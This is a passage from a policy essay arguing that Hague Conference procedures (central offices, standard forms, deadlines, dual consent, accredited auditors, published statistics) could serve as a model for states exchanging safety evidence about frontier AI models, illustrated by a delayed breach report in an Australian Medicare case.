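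The United States and China, the two main host states, both belong to the HCCH, so they at least know the Hague method, but knowing it doesn't commit them to using it. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry signed a memorandum with the HCCH on closer cooperation. The HCCH's secretary general, Christophe Bernasconi, said that states should respect differences between their legal systems "while recognizing the need to connect these systems" (Shao, 2026, *GGI shares similarities with HCCH's multilateralism, says HCCH secretary general*). He also hoped that China would join more of the conventions. The child abduction convention, for example, applies in Hong Kong and Macau but not in mainland China.

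The conditions therefore hold reasonably well for contained incidents and for models already on sale in a sector that the requesting state regulates, but not for unreleased models or anything a host state treats as secret. The analogy is a reason to copy the Hague procedures, but not to expect them to make a host state hand over what it wants to keep.

### What carries over

A named office is the simplest feature to copy, and it could have saved time in the Medicare case. OpenAI's email sat in a public tip-off inbox for almost 36 hours before Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it in a daily sweep. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. A duty officer with a list of people to call could have prevented most of that delay, though not the weeks that passed before OpenAI wrote. Kwon said the company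 had learnt that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", so the first message should not have to wait for a complete account.

Standard forms would make that first message easier to send and read. In March 2026, HCCH members approved a new model form for requests under the 1996 child protection convention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists several things an AI form could build on, including common categories of incident, compatible event records and a reliable way to identify the model. It recommends that states seek compatible safety evidence "rather than identical legal systems". The Hague conventions take the same approach, which may be their most useful lesson for AI. Brazil and the United States, for example, could agree on what a test report must contain without agreeing on which models to ban.

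Deadlines carry over to AI oversight too, but missing one needs to have a consequence. The 1965 convention on serving documents lets states allow their judges to proceed if no certificate of delivery arrives within six months. An AI agreement could let the requesting state treat a model as untested, and keep it out of hospitals or banks, if the host state has not answered within, say, 30 days. A state can often do this already under its own law, but under an agreement the host state would have accepted the restriction in advance and would find it harder to call it a trade barrier.

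For sensitive uses like these, the adoption convention's rule of dual consent would go further by requiring both states to agree before the model went into service. The host state would confirm which version its testers had examined and what they had found, and the receiving state would confirm that its hospitals had the staff and safeguards to use that version.

Accredited private bodies could handle some of the confidential evidence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private organisations work across borders more readily than governments do, and so offer the best long-term route to international collaboration, though it recommends that the United States concentrate on its own system first. If Brazil and the United States both authorised an auditor, as the adoption convention requires for accredited bodies working abroad, the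 auditor could read a developer's full results and tell Brazil only whether the model had met an agreed standard. This would protect trade secrets fairly well but help less with national security, because an export order like the one in June could bind the auditor too.

Statistics would be easy to collect if the offices planned for them from the start. Germany, Hungary and Sweden already handle cross-border child support with a shared system called iSupport, which can compile figures in a standard format. Offices for frontier AI could publish how many requests they received, how long they took to answer and how often they refused on each ground, without revealing anything about a particular model. Within a few years, other governments could see whether a host state refused on security grounds occasionally or nearly every time.
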